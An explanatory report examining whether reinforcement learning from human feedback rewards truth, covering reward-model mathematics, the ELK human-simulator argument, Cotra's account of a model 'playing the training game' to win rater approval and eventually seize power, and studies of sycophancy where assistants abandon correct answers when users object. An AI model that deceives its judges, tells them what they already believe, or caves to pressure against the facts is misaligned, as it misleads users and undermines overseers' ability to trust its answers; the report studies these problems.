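# Whether Human Feedback Rewards Truth: Consistency, Checkability, Tool Verification and Cross-Examination as Training Signals

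## How ratings become a reward, and what it means for a reward to track truth

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A language model is a program that continues a text. It is first trained to predict the next word across a vast body of writing, which makes it fluent, but that writing includes rumour, fiction and advertising as well as good answers. RLHF comes after this first training. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model is trained further to produce answers that the second scores highly.

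People disagree about what training on human ratings teaches a model. Some think it learns to give true answers, because people mostly prefer them to false ones. Others think it learns to give whatever answers its judges approve of, and so learns to be truthful only where the judges notice and reward truth.

### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built the InstructGPT models from its earlier GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters. (A rater is paid to judge answers for training; a user asks their own questions.) OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate written examples of good answers to about 13,000 prompts, which produced the starting model.

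For each of some 33,000 prompts, a rater then ranked between four and nine answers, most of them sampled from the starting model. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that every answer shown may be wrong, in which case the winner is only the least bad. Raters also disagree; those in the InstructGPT project agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

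From these pairs the developers fit a reward model. It is a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score r. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects scores to choices:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Solving the formula for the score gap gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the observed share of comparisons that A wins. If raters prefer A to B 70% of the time, the fitted gap is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85.

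Training fits the reward model by minimizing a penalty of −ln P for each comparison, where P is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. When raters split 70/30, the average penalty is 0.69 for a score gap of 0, 0.61 for a gap of 0.85, and 0.73 for a gap of 2, so training settles near 0.85. Because only the gap matters, scores of 0.85 and 0 fit exactly as well as scores of 10.85 and 10. In *Lecture 2* of his RLHF course, Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". Real preferences drift over time and change with the framing of the question, and Lambert adds in *Lecture 8* that a single score has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone and length together.

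The formula's only inputs are two scores and a record of which answer won, so it doesn't account for whether either answer is true. Suppose a user asks whether antibiotics will shorten a cold. They won't, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. Answer A says yes, warmly and with a dosing schedule, and answer B says no. If 70 of 100 raters pick A, its score ends up 0.85 higher than B's. The raters' expertise doesn't affect this gap, so it would be the same even if the 30 who picked B were all doctors.

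Truth can therefore affect the reward only through the raters, so their instructions matter a great deal. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to consider truthfulness, but the raters prioritized helpfulness when labelling the training data. OpenAI reversed that order only for the final evaluations. Even so, on tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This is some evidence that rewarding approval also improves truthfulness, but the comparison includes the effect of training on written examples, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the reward.

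### Training against the score

The last step changes the language model itself, which in this role goes by the name of the policy: a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Left alone, this would push the policy towards anything the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and maximise the average of

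r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y given x) / π₀(y given x) )

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy, π₀ the starting model and β the strength of the penalty. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of training methods, β was 0.05 in most runs. At that setting, an answer that the policy has come to give ten times as often as the starting model did loses 0.05 × ln 10, or about 0.12. Set against a score gap of 0.85 this is cheap (reward models differ in their scales, so the comparison is only a rough one).

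*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy's answers close to the kind the reward model saw in training, where its scores are somewhat reliable. But the penalty also ties the policy to the starting model, which has misconceptions of its own. If the starting model tends to recommend antibiotics for colds, the penalty makes that habit harder to train away.

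Best-of-N is a simpler way to use the score that leaves the policy unchanged. One draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Optimization pressure is how strongly selection or training favours high-reward answers, and it increases with a larger N or a smaller β.

### Truthful, honest and calibrated

People use "truth" loosely for several properties of an answer, and RLHF affects each differently. An answer is truthful if its claims are true, and honest if it matches what the model itself represents as true. *Truthful AI* (2021), a long paper on standards for AI speech, similarly distinguishes systems that state only what is true from systems that state only what they believe.

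In the cold example, a model that has learned the folk belief that antibiotics help, and recommends them, is honest but untruthful. A model that represents the correct answer but recommends antibiotics because the user plainly wants a prescription is neither honest nor truthful. A model that has learned the folk belief but answers "no" because the user sounds like a pharmacist who would object gives a truthful answer dishonestly.

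*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition of calibration, that among all the answers to which a model assigns confidence p, a share p should be correct. A single reply can't show whether a stated confidence of 80% was right. Checking it takes a few hundred replies at 80%, of which about four in five should be correct. But as Finlay and colleagues point out, a model that states its own average accuracy every time can look well calibrated without indicating which answers are wrong.

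Of the three, a rater can observe only truthfulness, and only when they know the fact or can look it up. Judging honesty would require comparing the model's words with something inside the model, and the rater sees only the words. For this reason, Ouyang and colleagues measured truthfulness instead. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes honesty as "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses to be true.

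Researchers can partly get around this by questioning the model. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, first gave a model a task that created pressure to state a falsehood, such as drafting a press statement. They then asked it about the same fact several times in neutral terms, took a consistent answer as its belief, and counted a statement that contradicted this belief as a lie. None of the models whose rates they charted was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, although the highly capable ones tended to hold correct beliefs in over 70%. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, and the scenarios were built to tempt them to lie, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary conversation. But the results do show that a more accurate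 model isn't necessarily more honest, and a rater comparing two answers measures neither accuracy nor honesty.

Training can reward calibration directly when someone already knows the right answer. The usual method deducts the squared difference between the model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) from its reward. A model that is right 70% of the time loses 0.21 on average if it says 70% and 0.30 if it says 100%, so overclaiming lowers its reward. Finlay and colleagues keep a separate reward for correct answers, because otherwise a model could score well by giving wrong answers and stating low confidence in them. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no calibration penalty, and *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for training on self-consistency, cites findings that it can make calibration worse.

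Terminology varies between sources. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models uses "truthful" to mean asserting only what the model believes, which this report calls honesty. Similarly, *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses "faithful calibration" to mean that a model's wording matches its internal confidence, whether or not that confidence fits the facts.

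### What "correlates with truth" can mean

Defenders and critics of RLHF often agree that human approval correlates with truth but draw opposite conclusions, partly because that statement can mean at least three different things.

The weakest is that true answers win on average, over all the prompts in the data. A stronger claim is that they win in conflict, meaning on those prompts where the rival is a falsehood that people would like to hear. The first can hold while the second fails, as these invented numbers show:

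| Prompts | Number | True answer preferred | Score gap, true minus false |
|---|---|---|---|
| False rival has no special appeal | 900 | 80% | +1.39 |
| False rival is pleasing | 100 | 30% | −0.85 |
| All prompts | 1,000 | 75% | |

True answers win three comparisons in four here. Yet a reward model that predicts these raters perfectly will score the pleasing falsehood 0.85 higher on a hundred prompts, and training against it will move the policy towards falsehood on those prompts. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters would only make the estimate of −0.85 more precise. Experiments on sycophancy (endorsing a user's view when it is false or unsound) are in effect attempts to find real figures for the middle row.

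The remaining claim is that true answers still win among the highest-scoring ones. This can fail even on a single prompt where true answers do well overall. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are true and score 1, 18% are clumsy falsehoods that score 0, and 2% are polished falsehoods, such as ones citing an invented clinical trial, that score 2. A true answer outscores a false one in 90% of comparisons. Drawing one answer gives a falsehood 20% of the time. Best-of-4 cuts this to about 8%, because a clumsy falsehood almost never scores highest of the four. Best-of-100 raises it to about 87%, because a hundred draws usually include a polished falsehood.

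*Truthful AI* describes the same worry informally. Communicating truths is often useful, so selecting for usefulness favours them up to a point, but in many situations a strategically chosen falsehood could still do better. How soon training reaches that point depends partly on the reward model. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, runs with larger reward models benefited from a weaker penalty, which fits earlier findings that better reward models are harder to over-optimize.

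A high win rate for true answers in a dataset therefore shows only that true answers are rewarded more on average. Early in training, whether the policy becomes more truthful depends on the covariance between reward and truth among its answers to a given prompt. Later, it depends on whether the highest-scoring answers are true.

### Four signals that might favour true answers

If raters' approval is an imperfect guide to truth, developers can try to add to the reward a signal that true answers have and false ones lack. Researchers have proposed four such signals: consistency, checkability, tool verification and cross-examination. Some of them work through the rater, and others don't involve the rater.

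Consistency is agreement among a model's answers across repeated samples, rephrasings or related questions. A rater who reads only one answer cannot judge this, so a program or a second model usually compares the answers and turns the result directly into a reward.

Checkability is how far a judge can verify an answer with the time, information and skill available. It affects the reward because raters can mark down only the errors they can find.

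Tool verification means scoring an answer with an external procedure, such as a unit test for code, a proof checker or a search of sources. The result can be used directly as the reward, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or it can determine which answer is marked as better in the pairs used to train a reward model.

In cross-examination, a person or another model asks follow-up questions about an answer to look for contradictions or missing support. If a rater reads the exchange before deciding, it affects training through the rater's judgement. If a second model both asks the questions and scores the answer, the reward is computed directly from that score.

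## Three views of what human feedback rewards

How much these signals could add depends on what ordinary feedback already rewards, and people give three main answers. On the truth view, approval mostly rewards truth, because a false answer is harder to keep up than a true one. On the approval view, it rewards whatever the judge believes, so a model that predicts the judge does at least as well as an honest one. On the oversight view, the link between approval and truth has no fixed strength, and developers can strengthen it by helping the judge. (A judge here is anyone whose verdict becomes a reward, whether a rater or a user.)

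### The truth view

Some of the clearest statements of the truth view come from people who doubt it. Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), describes arguments she has heard that honesty is an especially natural or simple strategy, so training might settle on it even if some dishonest strategy received slightly more reward. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, find a related idea plausible at first sight. A model must work out what is going on to predict events, so the most natural way for it to answer questions may be to put that understanding into words. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, jokingly called the most relaxed form of the view "RLHF YOLO" in his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). This is the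 hope that human feedback will simply generalize to tasks people can't judge.

None of these authors combines consistency, spot checks, tools and questioning into one argument. Assembled from their separate points and the four signals, it runs as follows:

1. Judges don't score each answer in isolation. Over a long training run, they or their programs compare answers with one another, look up some of the claims, run tools on others and ask follow-up questions.
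2. A false answer keeps scoring well only if the model's other answers fit it and it also gets past the lookups, the tools and the questions.
3. A true answer needs no such arrangements. True claims agree with one another, and the model has already learned a great many of them by predicting text.
4. When several policies score equally well, training tends to find the one that is simplest to represent or cheapest to compute.
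5. So training tends to find the policy that tells the truth.

If a judge asks the model that recommends antibiotics for a cold what causes colds and what antibiotics act on, the model must either contradict itself or get one of those answers wrong too. If it now claims that antibiotics kill viruses, its answers about flu and about why doctors refuse prescriptions must also change, and they will conflict with any medical reference. Viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria, so the correct answer, that antibiotics don't treat colds, follows from two facts that the model needs anyway.

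Much of the argument depends on premise 4, and Christiano and colleagues explain why it might favour honesty. An honest model, which reports what it represents as true, needs only a link from each human concept to the matching part of its own knowledge. A model that works out what a person would believe has to contain a model of that person, including how the person's beliefs bear on each other. The honest model may also need less computation, because it can reuse conclusions it has already reached, while predicting the person means running the person's reasoning afresh, even for a simple question.

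Comparing answers could widen this advantage. Twenty yes-or-no questions allow about a million combinations of answers, and a dishonest model has to pick a consistent one. If the judge chooses at random which answers to compare, the model can't easily predict which of its false answers will be compared with each other. Answering honestly might then be the easiest way to pass.

The truth view can hold even when raters are careless. Suppose raters pick the true answer 70% of the time on every prompt, and their mistakes come from tiredness or haste. No policy can predict those mistakes, so telling the truth is still the best strategy. The view does require that raters' errors are mostly unpredictable, or that exploiting the more predictable ones leaves a policy worse off.

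No judge can check the answers to many questions, and for these the view relies on generalization. Christiano and colleagues describe a baseline strategy of training a model only on questions easy enough for people to be very confident of the answers, and hoping it will also answer harder ones honestly. They think people who are generally optimistic about AI alignment often implicitly rely on something like this working.

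### The approval view

Christiano and colleagues then argue that the baseline could fail, using an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. A model called the predictor takes in camera footage and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted footage and choose plans that seem to keep the diamond safe.

Some plans keep the diamond safe. Others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted footage looks just as good. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must have taken the tampering into account, so in some sense it has the information missing from the footage. The developers add a second component, the reporter, that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on cases where people know what happened.

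At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator finds the part of the predictor that represents the diamond's location and reports it. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and reports that. If a thief carries the diamond off in plain view, both report that it is gone. If the thief first puts up a fake screen that no person could detect, the translator still reports that the diamond is gone, but the simulator reports that it is there.

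When people have labelled every training case correctly, the two reporters earn the same reward, so the data doesn't favour the translator. If people have missed some tampering and labelled those cases "yes", the translator loses reward for answering them correctly, while the simulator loses none. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a forum post on the problem, points out that the name "simulator" can mislead. The reporter may have learned to reason from the evidence much as a person would, without any aim of imitating people. Other bad reporters could also fit the training data.

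A rater who reads an answer is in the position of the people watching the footage. Stated for RLHF, the argument is:

1. The reward for an answer depends on what the judge believes about it.
2. Judges are sometimes wrong, and many of their errors follow patterns.
3. A capable model can learn those patterns.
4. A policy that gives the answer the judge believes therefore earns as much as an honest policy where the judge is right, and more where the judge is wrong.
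5. Training makes policies that earn more reward more likely.
6. So wherever judges make predictable errors, training favours predicting the judge over being honest.

A policy can outscore honesty even if it misses most of the judge's errors. Suppose an answer earns 1 if it matches the judge's belief and 0 otherwise, and the judge is wrong on 10% of questions. A policy that knows and states the truth averages 0.90. A policy that always guesses the judge's belief does better only if more than 90% of its guesses are right. But a policy can also tell the truth unless it is more than 50% sure that the judge holds a particular false belief, and state that belief instead. If it correctly spots a quarter of the judge's errors and raises no false alarms, it averages 0.925. The best such mixture can't do worse than honesty, because always telling the truth is one of the options.

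Cotra makes the same argument with an imaginary company, Magma, which uses human feedback to train a model called Alex on many kinds of task. By the end, Alex understands a good deal about its own training, including the psychology of its raters. She compares Alex to a student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marking. Such a model would get the most reward by "playing the training game", which means making its behaviour look as good as possible to the raters and disregarding what they intended whenever that increases its reward.

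In one of Cotra's examples, the Catholic Church trains Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably get more reward by hiding or softening the discovery than by announcing it. Most of the opportunities she describes are less dramatic, such as trying to seem more hardworking, leaning towards its raters' political opinions, or putting its effort into the parts of a task that they notice. Cotra also argues that such a model would eventually try to seize power. That conclusion depends on several further assumptions, which the point about reward doesn't need. The point doesn't even require Alex to understand its training, since reward can reinforce a habit of agreeing with people in a model that doesn't understand why agreement is rewarded.

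Cotra considers several remedies, including hiring better raters, making the model justify its choices, testing it in situations designed to tempt it, and penalizing bad behaviour discovered later. She expects these measures to remove most everyday problems, but thinks they would only "change the nature of the game". More thoughtful raters still have blind spots, and Alex would learn those instead. In her view, honesty can at best earn as much reward as playing the game, and only if training contains no situation in which Alex could realize that dishonesty would earn more.

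Cotra responds to the claim that honesty is simpler by considering cases where dishonesty earns more reward. In those cases, Cotra argues, it would be risky to count on training being powerful enough to produce a world-changing system but too weak to find a strategy that reliably earns more. That seems a good reply when the differences in reward are large and frequent. It seems weaker if dishonesty earns more on only one prompt in ten thousand, because training might never find so small an advantage.

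When the two strategies tie, simplicity could still decide between them, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that it must favour honesty. How complex a simulation of a person has to be depends on how complicated the person's beliefs are, whereas a translator's complexity depends on the predictor, which grows more complicated as models become more capable. If a predictor represented a room as atoms, its translator would have to work out which arrangements of atoms count as people. Past some point, simulating the person might be simpler than translating.

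Reporting what people will believe might also take less computation than reporting what is true. Suppose a thief first rigs the camera so that nobody will ever detect a theft, and only then decides whether to take the diamond. Once the camera is rigged, people will believe the diamond is safe whatever the thief decides. A reporter trained to use as little computation as possible could stop there and report the diamond safe, without working out whether the thief takes it.

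One proposed safeguard was to penalize any reporter that developers could easily adapt to predict people. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's review of outside proposals, gives a counterexample in which a human simulator's inner workings are so tangled that nobody could adapt it to anything else. If simulation is much simpler and faster than translation to begin with, the tangled simulator would still be simpler and faster than the honest reporter.

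Christiano and colleagues are less sure about comparing answers across many questions, which would require a bad reporter to look consistent under every comparison the judge can make. They suspect that some false story will always pass, since otherwise consistency alone would establish the truth. In practice, people also need other criteria, such as simplicity, to choose between consistent stories. The work of finding a false story that passes may also depend more on how the judge thinks than on how complicated the world is. But they call this argument "very far from watertight", and think some consistency check might give honesty a large computational advantage. If so, the truth view would be right about models that face that check.

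Their method also limits what the SmartVault example can show. They reject a training strategy if they can describe one plausible case where it fails, because they want strategies that work however capable models become. The human simulator is therefore a reason to think that training on human judgements could produce a model that tells people what they already believe, but how often this happens in practice is an empirical question.

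### The oversight view

Holders of the oversight view can accept that judges pay for what they believe. They add that a judge's beliefs depend on the time, information and help available, all of which developers can change. The argument, mostly from Leike, is:

1. Judging an answer is often easier than producing one.
2. Where judging is still too hard, a model can do part of the work by pointing out possible flaws, which leaves the judge only to confirm them.
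3. With this help the judge makes fewer mistakes, so fewer false answers earn a reward.
4. A more accurate reward trains better models, and some of those can serve as better assistants for judging still harder tasks.
5. So how closely approval tracks truth depends on how developers arrange the judging, and they can keep raising it as models improve.

For premise 1, *Lessons from Jan Leike*, a compilation of his remarks, quotes him saying in 2022 that he finds it much easier to tell whether a research idea is promising than to have a good one. For premise 2, he gives the example of a bug in a large body of code in another talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023). Finding the bug may mean reading all of the code, but confirming it takes far less work once someone points to the faulty line. Similarly, a rater with ten minutes may not find a single error in a long answer, but could check it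 in one minute if a model quoted the incorrect sentence and the source that contradicts it.

Premise 4 makes this a plan for more capable models. Each generation of models helps people judge the next, which researchers call recursive reward modelling. Debate, in which two models argue before a judge, is a related proposal.

On this view the judge doesn't have to catch every falsehood. Suppose a pleasing falsehood gets a reward of 1 if the judge misses the flaw and −k if the judge finds it, while the unwelcome true answer gets 0. If the judge finds the flaw with probability c, the falsehood's average reward is (1 − c) − ck, which is positive only when c is below 1/(1 + k). Catching half of these falsehoods is therefore enough to remove their advantage when k = 1, and catching a fifth is enough when k = 4.

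Someone who holds the approval view can reply that c varies between falsehoods. A policy can learn which flaws the judge tends to miss, even with help, and make only those. The average detection rate then matters less than the rate for the best-hidden errors. Raising k would also increase the penalty on true answers, because judges sometimes see flaws that aren't there.

Leike thought early evidence for premise 2 was encouraging. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he cited an OpenAI project in which people found 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques. He concluded that helping people judge was easier than he had thought. He also suggested less encouraging explanations, such as that the raters weren't very careful, or that even models that aren't very smart are good at noticing random flaws. *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*,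 a commentary on the project, also accepts that the critiques helped but looks forward to "a much clearer win".

OpenAI itself reported two problems with the project that matter more for this argument. People can evaluate a summary in about ten minutes, so they didn't badly need help with the task. The models were also better at recognizing a poor answer than at explaining what was wrong with it, and this gap didn't appear to shrink as models grew. If it persists, an assistant may represent an answer as false and still fail to give the judge a reason to reject it. Leike has remained cautious. *Lessons from Jan Leike* quotes him in January 2026 as writing that alignment was still on easy mode, "since our models aren't really superhuman yet."

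In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, and his colleagues examine how far better judging could go. They start by having a trusted person run the SmartVault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits weakness 9, while an observer checks 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer will answer incorrectly and lose reward, while an honest one will not.

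As the oversight view predicts, changing who does the labelling rewards honesty where it previously went unrewarded. But this isn't a general solution. A reporter could simulate a more thorough person, who checks all hundred weaknesses, and still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands. Christiano and colleagues next suppose that AI assistants teach people as much as possible about the world, and that proposals such as debate and recursive reward modelling all work as hoped. Even then, they argue, training a model to predict something may take far fewer resources than training one that can explain it. A future system might predict how proteins fold with far fewer resources than any assistant would need to teach a biologist why they fold that way. With realistic resources, even the best-informed judge would still miss some things, and a reporter could simulate that judge.

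Having people adopt the model's own way of describing the world could also fail, because the description that predicts best might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "thief". People would again be unsure how to label the cases they care about.

These objections concern models that have knowledge no assisted person could acquire. They do little to weaken the oversight view on questions that a well-equipped judge can settle, such as whether a quotation is real or a dosage is safe. On those questions, the disagreement is mostly about whether developers will pay for the judge's assistants and whether the assistants share the errors they are meant to find.

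### Where the views part

All three views allow that true answers beat false ones on average. They differ on four points: what people prefer when the truth is unwelcome, what stronger optimization does, whether each of the four signals separates true answers from false ones, and whether the signals fail together. The authors seldom put their positions as predictions, but the premises imply these:

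| Disputed point | Truth view | Approval view | Oversight view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference when the truth is unwelcome | Truth usually wins; errors are scattered | The pleasing or familiar falsehood wins on recognizable topics | The falsehood often wins with unaided judges and loses with well-equipped ones |
| Stronger optimization | Approval and accuracy rise together | Approval keeps rising while accuracy stalls or falls | Accuracy stalls later as judging improves |
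| Consistency | Favours truth, because false stories are costly to maintain | Favours any settled story, true or false | Helps when it gives judges contradictions to investigate |
| Checkability | Matters less, because honesty carries over from easy questions | Honesty pays only as far as judges can check | Matters most, and developers can raise it |
| Tool verification | Makes falsehood costlier still | Rewards whatever passes the tool | Corrects the judge on claims that the tool covers |
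| Cross-examination | Exposes falsehoods | Rewards answers that sound convincing under questioning | Works if the judge can follow and confirm the objections |
| Joint failure of the signals | Rare | Common, because policies learn the gaps that remain | Depends on whether the checks draw on separate evidence |

The truth view requires raters' errors in preference comparisons to be scattered, while the approval view predicts that they cluster where a falsehood flatters the user or repeats a popular misconception. Evidence for the oversight view would have to come from judging the same comparisons twice, with and without help.

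An experiment on optimization needs a measure of truth that is not part of the reward. Researchers can then keep the judges fixed, train harder, and see whether accuracy keeps rising with approval. An early rise in accuracy would do little to distinguish the views, because their predictions differ only once most of the remaining errors are ones that judges miss. If accuracy stalls later when judges have more help, that favours the oversight view.

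Of the four signals, checkability separates the views most clearly. Suppose developers train a model on questions that judges can check, then test it on questions that only the researchers can check. The truth view implies that the model will answer both sets about equally honestly. The approval view gives no reason to expect this, because a human simulator would answer the first set correctly but give the judge's mistaken beliefs on the second.

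Combining the signals works much better if they fail independently than if they miss the same errors. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers are false, that each of the four checks catches half of the false ones, and that true answers always pass. If the checks fail independently, one false answer in sixteen gets through all four, and about 1.5% of the answers that pass are false. If all four miss the same errors, half of the false answers get through, and about 11% of the answers that pass are false. The folk belief about antibiotics could get past all four checks. A model that has learned it will give it in sample after sample, a rater may share it, a careless search may turn up pages that repeat it, and a second model trained on those pages may not flag it.

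## What raters and users prefer when a true answer competes with a pleasing one

The truth view and the approval view differ on whether people choose a true answer over a pleasing false one. Researchers can study this without training a policy, by looking at which answers people choose and what those answers have in common.

### Truth and agreement in ordinary comparisons

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset in which people had picked the more helpful of two. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was better written, and which agreed better with views the user had stated or implied. They then fitted a formula to predict the winner:

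P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

Each φ is +1 if A has more of that feature, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and each α is that feature's weight. This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the score gap expressed as a sum over features. With 23 features, it correctly predicted the raters' choice in 71.3% of held-out comparisons, close to the roughly 72% achieved by a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

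Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors of an answer being preferred, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.24.

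These results give both views some support, because raters rewarded truth and, separately, agreement with the user. Suppose answer A is more truthful, answer B agrees better with the user, and they are equal on everything else. The two weights then favor different answers. Since neither weight is above about 0.24, the formula puts A's chance of winning between 44% and 56%, which is close to even.

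That estimate is rough because the formula gives truthfulness the same weight across all prompts. Raters might care less about truth when the user wants to hear something false, and the analysis would average out this difference. The truthfulness labels also came from GPT-4, so if both GPT-4 and the raters missed an error, the analysis treated the pair as tied on truth.

### Corrections against persuasive errors

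Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions to study this conflict directly. About half came from either TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common false beliefs, or a podcast that debunks health fads. GPT-4 proposed the rest, and one of the researchers checked them. The team sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty by the probability that Claude 2, then a current Anthropic model, assigned to each being true. The easiest include the claim that sound can travel through a vacuum, and the hardest include the claim that the sun is yellow when viewed from space.

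In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The researchers prepared three replies: one that only corrected the user, one that corrected the user and explained why, and one that argued persuasively that the user was right. To make the sycophantic reply as strong as possible, they sampled 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

The reward model used to train Claude 2, which was itself trained partly on human comparisons, scored the sycophantic reply higher than the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. The correction with an explanation usually outscored the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it lost 45% of the time.

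The 95% figure reflects a preference for detail as well as for agreement. A bare correction is a poor answer even for someone who wants the truth, and the researchers didn't compare it with an equally bare agreement. The 45% figure is more informative because both replies give reasons. But only the false reply was the best of 4,096 attempts, so the figure is better evidence about the polished falsehoods that a strongly optimized policy might produce than about the answers raters usually see. The difficulty scale also came from Claude 2's own estimates, so it isn't surprising that a reward model built for Claude 2 did worst on the items rated hardest.

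For each pair, the researchers then asked five crowdworkers to choose between the sycophantic reply and the explained correction. The crowdworkers were not the users who held the misconceptions, and they could not use the internet or other fact-checking tools. They also tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

Nobody was flattering these crowdworkers, so their mistakes probably came more from not knowing the answer than from vanity. This supports a mild form of the approval view's argument, in which a falsehood wins because the rater believes it. Whether asking more people would help depends on how the mistakes are distributed. If each rater independently picks the true answer 70% of the time, a majority of five picks it 84% of the time. On a topic where only 40% of raters pick it, a majority of five picks it 32% of the time, and adding raters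 lowers that figure further.

### When the user objects to a correct answer

Sharma and colleagues also tested how assistants respond to pressure. They put questions from standard test sets to Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and replied to each answer with, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 changed its answer on 32% of questions and Claude 1.3 on 86%. GPT-4 admitted to a mistake on 42% and Claude 1.3 on 98%, whether or not there had been one. Switches from right to wrong were more common than switches from wrong to right, and Claude 1.3's accuracy fell by 27% on average. The pattern was the same among answers to which a model had given at least 95% confidence.

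Giving way to an objection is sometimes justified. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and users object to a tenth of its right answers and half of its wrong ones. After an objection, the chance that the answer was right is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.10), or 44%, so doubt would be reasonable. In the experiment, the objection followed every answer and so carried no information, but the models had no way to detect this. Their fault was that they so often replaced a correct answer with an incorrect one when they could have rechecked their reasoning.

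In other tests, the assistants gave warmer feedback on an argument or poem when the user said they liked it or had written it. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop for Llama 2. When users credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often went along with it, even though they could name the right poet if asked.

These findings describe trained models, so they are only indirect evidence about the people who rated them. The models are also old. A more recent paper, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), measured 13 versions of open models from five families at different stages of training. Dropping a stated answer when the user objected was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text, but present in every version with later training.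 When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

The habit of giving in to users mostly appears after the first stage of training, which fits the idea that raters reward it. But the later stages also include imitation of written examples, which could teach a deferential manner before any rater has compared two answers. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers measure sycophancy, objects that the field doesn't evaluate how people perceive the answers it labels sycophantic. Without that, evidence that models give in doesn't show whether people like it.

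### Confident wording and the errors raters miss

An answer can also please by sounding confident, even when the user has no opinion for it to agree with. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied this with news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from several models. In the first experiment, one group of crowdworkers scored 900 texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality, and a different group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error. Of these, refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the material in the prompt lowered it much less.

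The second experiment suggests that people often put little weight on factual errors because they don't notice them, rather than because they don't mind them. Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions to the prompts, asking models to write cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language. Crowdworkers checked the resulting 1,500 texts, and the researchers then checked 300 of them to estimate how many errors were really there.

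| Style of answer | Texts with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers | First figure as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The researchers found roughly twice the error rate in assertive texts as in cautious ones, while the rate crowdworkers reported was more than two thirds lower for the assertive texts. Complexity made little difference to the errors crowdworkers reported. The researchers suggest that the cautious texts had fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims.

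The researchers' subset works out to about 60 texts per style, so the doubling rests on only a few texts. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they concede that their ratings weren't strictly unbiased. The table leaves out refusals, which rose from 3.5% of answers to 24% under the cautious instruction. Still, the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too wide for small samples to explain. It is a problem for the view that human feedback rewards truth, because the crowdworkers' oversights followed a pattern that a policy could learn.

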